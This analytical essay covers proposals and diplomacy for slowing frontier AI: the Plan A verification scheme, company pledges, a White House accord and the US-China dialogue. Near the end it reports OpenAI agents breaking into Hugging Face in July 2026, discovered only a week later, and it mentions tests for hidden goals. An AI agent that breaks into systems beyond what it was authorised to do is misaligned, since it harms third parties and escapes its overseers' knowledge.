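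Each country would regulate its own companies and verify what the others were doing. The plan estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

The last principle deals with a danger that the deal itself creates. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down, a new race might begin with ten or even a hundred times as much. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a remedy in which each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began, either with a remote kill switch or because they stood in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy the centres without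 killing anyone or starting a world war.

This arrangement deters cheating with a threat of sabotage that the target has agreed to, which is more believable than a threat to bomb a nuclear power's territory. The threat might become less believable as the slowdown went on. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and AI does most of the work. Destroying the new data centres would by then wreck both economies, so a government might tolerate a good deal of cheating before it acted.

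A hidden project is another danger, though the paper predicts that one using smuggled chips would fall behind the open projects. By Epoch AI's estimates, even 1 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 equalled 110,000 to 170,000 H100 chips, enough for a large data centre. A hidden project could also use everything the other companies had to publish.

Friedman makes a more basic objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule, but it gives the country no reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders, technology and relative power change. He adds that countries would still have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and the original declarations. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal because it has no procedure for making decisions. If American experts judged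 a new model safe and Chinese experts disagreed, the plan would give them no way to settle the disagreement.

Kokotajlo doesn't expect such a deal to come easily. He compares it to the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials distrusted each other but were in constant contact, rather more than to a treaty that leaders sign and then leave to others. The authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it happens. Together, these guesses imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids disaster.

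MacAskill's proposal is modest enough that a government might accept it, but it leaves nearly everything to be settled in a month. Plan A would give researchers time to work on alignment, but it would require two rivals to agree for a decade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. It proposes halting dangerous progress until it is safe to resume, while leaving people free to use today's safe systems.

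Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. If he is right, the United States would lose less of its lead by going first than most people assume. Going first would also test whether Beijing wants to race.

### What the companies have promised

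In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them and coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate too. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for its competitors to do so. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

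Outside evaluators could matter a good deal, because they might give each company evidence about its competitors that it now lacks. But a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. It would have to give something up to coordinate its pace with others, and the companies have agreed to do that only in principle, without setting any limits. Antitrust law makes such coordination risky unless the government approves it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own. If one strong competitor stays out of an agreement, the rest have less reason to slow down.

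Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Donald Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its measures could help catch carelessness, but they wouldn't slow down a careful company. The accord does at least bring Meta and Musk's xAI into the same arrangement as Anthropic and OpenAI.

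### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, officials held the first round in September as part of trade negotiations. Both governments then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American wording doesn't show that the two governments have agreed to discuss AI far beyond human ability.

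The United States and China planned their next exchange for November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the American side. In a speech that month, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

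The main result of the meeting between Trump and Xi was an understanding about the military use of AI. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI shouldn't take major military action by itself. This is much broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

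The new promise is also weaker in one way, since VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from Shenzhen included it, while the 2024 promise appeared in public statements. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, which is similar but less specific. Nobody has said which military actions count as major, or whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in four seconds counts as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice.

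### Why neither government will slow down

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Bessent's reason, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, is that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But Trump also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, so the administration rejects only rules that might make the United States lose its lead.

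Beijing says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. It treats talks with Washington as useful but not as a substitute, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, a Chinese spokeswoman warned against closed and exclusive groups, the Chinese outlet Jiemian (2026) reported.

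China also has an obvious reason to resist an equal slowdown, which would keep it behind the United States. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes chips as one of the main disputes between the two countries. Beijing could easily see an American proposal for restraint as another export control. GovAI's model suggests that Washington would have to offer some technology in return, but it is now offering less.

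### Cooperation without a slowdown

Rivals can reduce some dangers while they compete. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack, and a quick, honest warning from Washington could have prevented retaliation. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a more self-interested argument from former American officials, who think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. But if each side joins the talks to learn the other's weaknesses, neither is likely to disclose much.

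The best subjects for cooperation make AI safer without slowing its development. A better test for hidden goals in AI systems would help both countries, and neither would lose its lead by sharing it. Sharing anything that also reveals capability could be risky, because in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, rivals who learn that they are nearly level may cut more corners on safety.

The Cold War is a fairly exact precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. The hotline was worth having, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal still grew about tenfold over the next 25 years.

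An AI hotline also helps only if someone knows what has happened. Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Until then, Washington would have had no warning to send.
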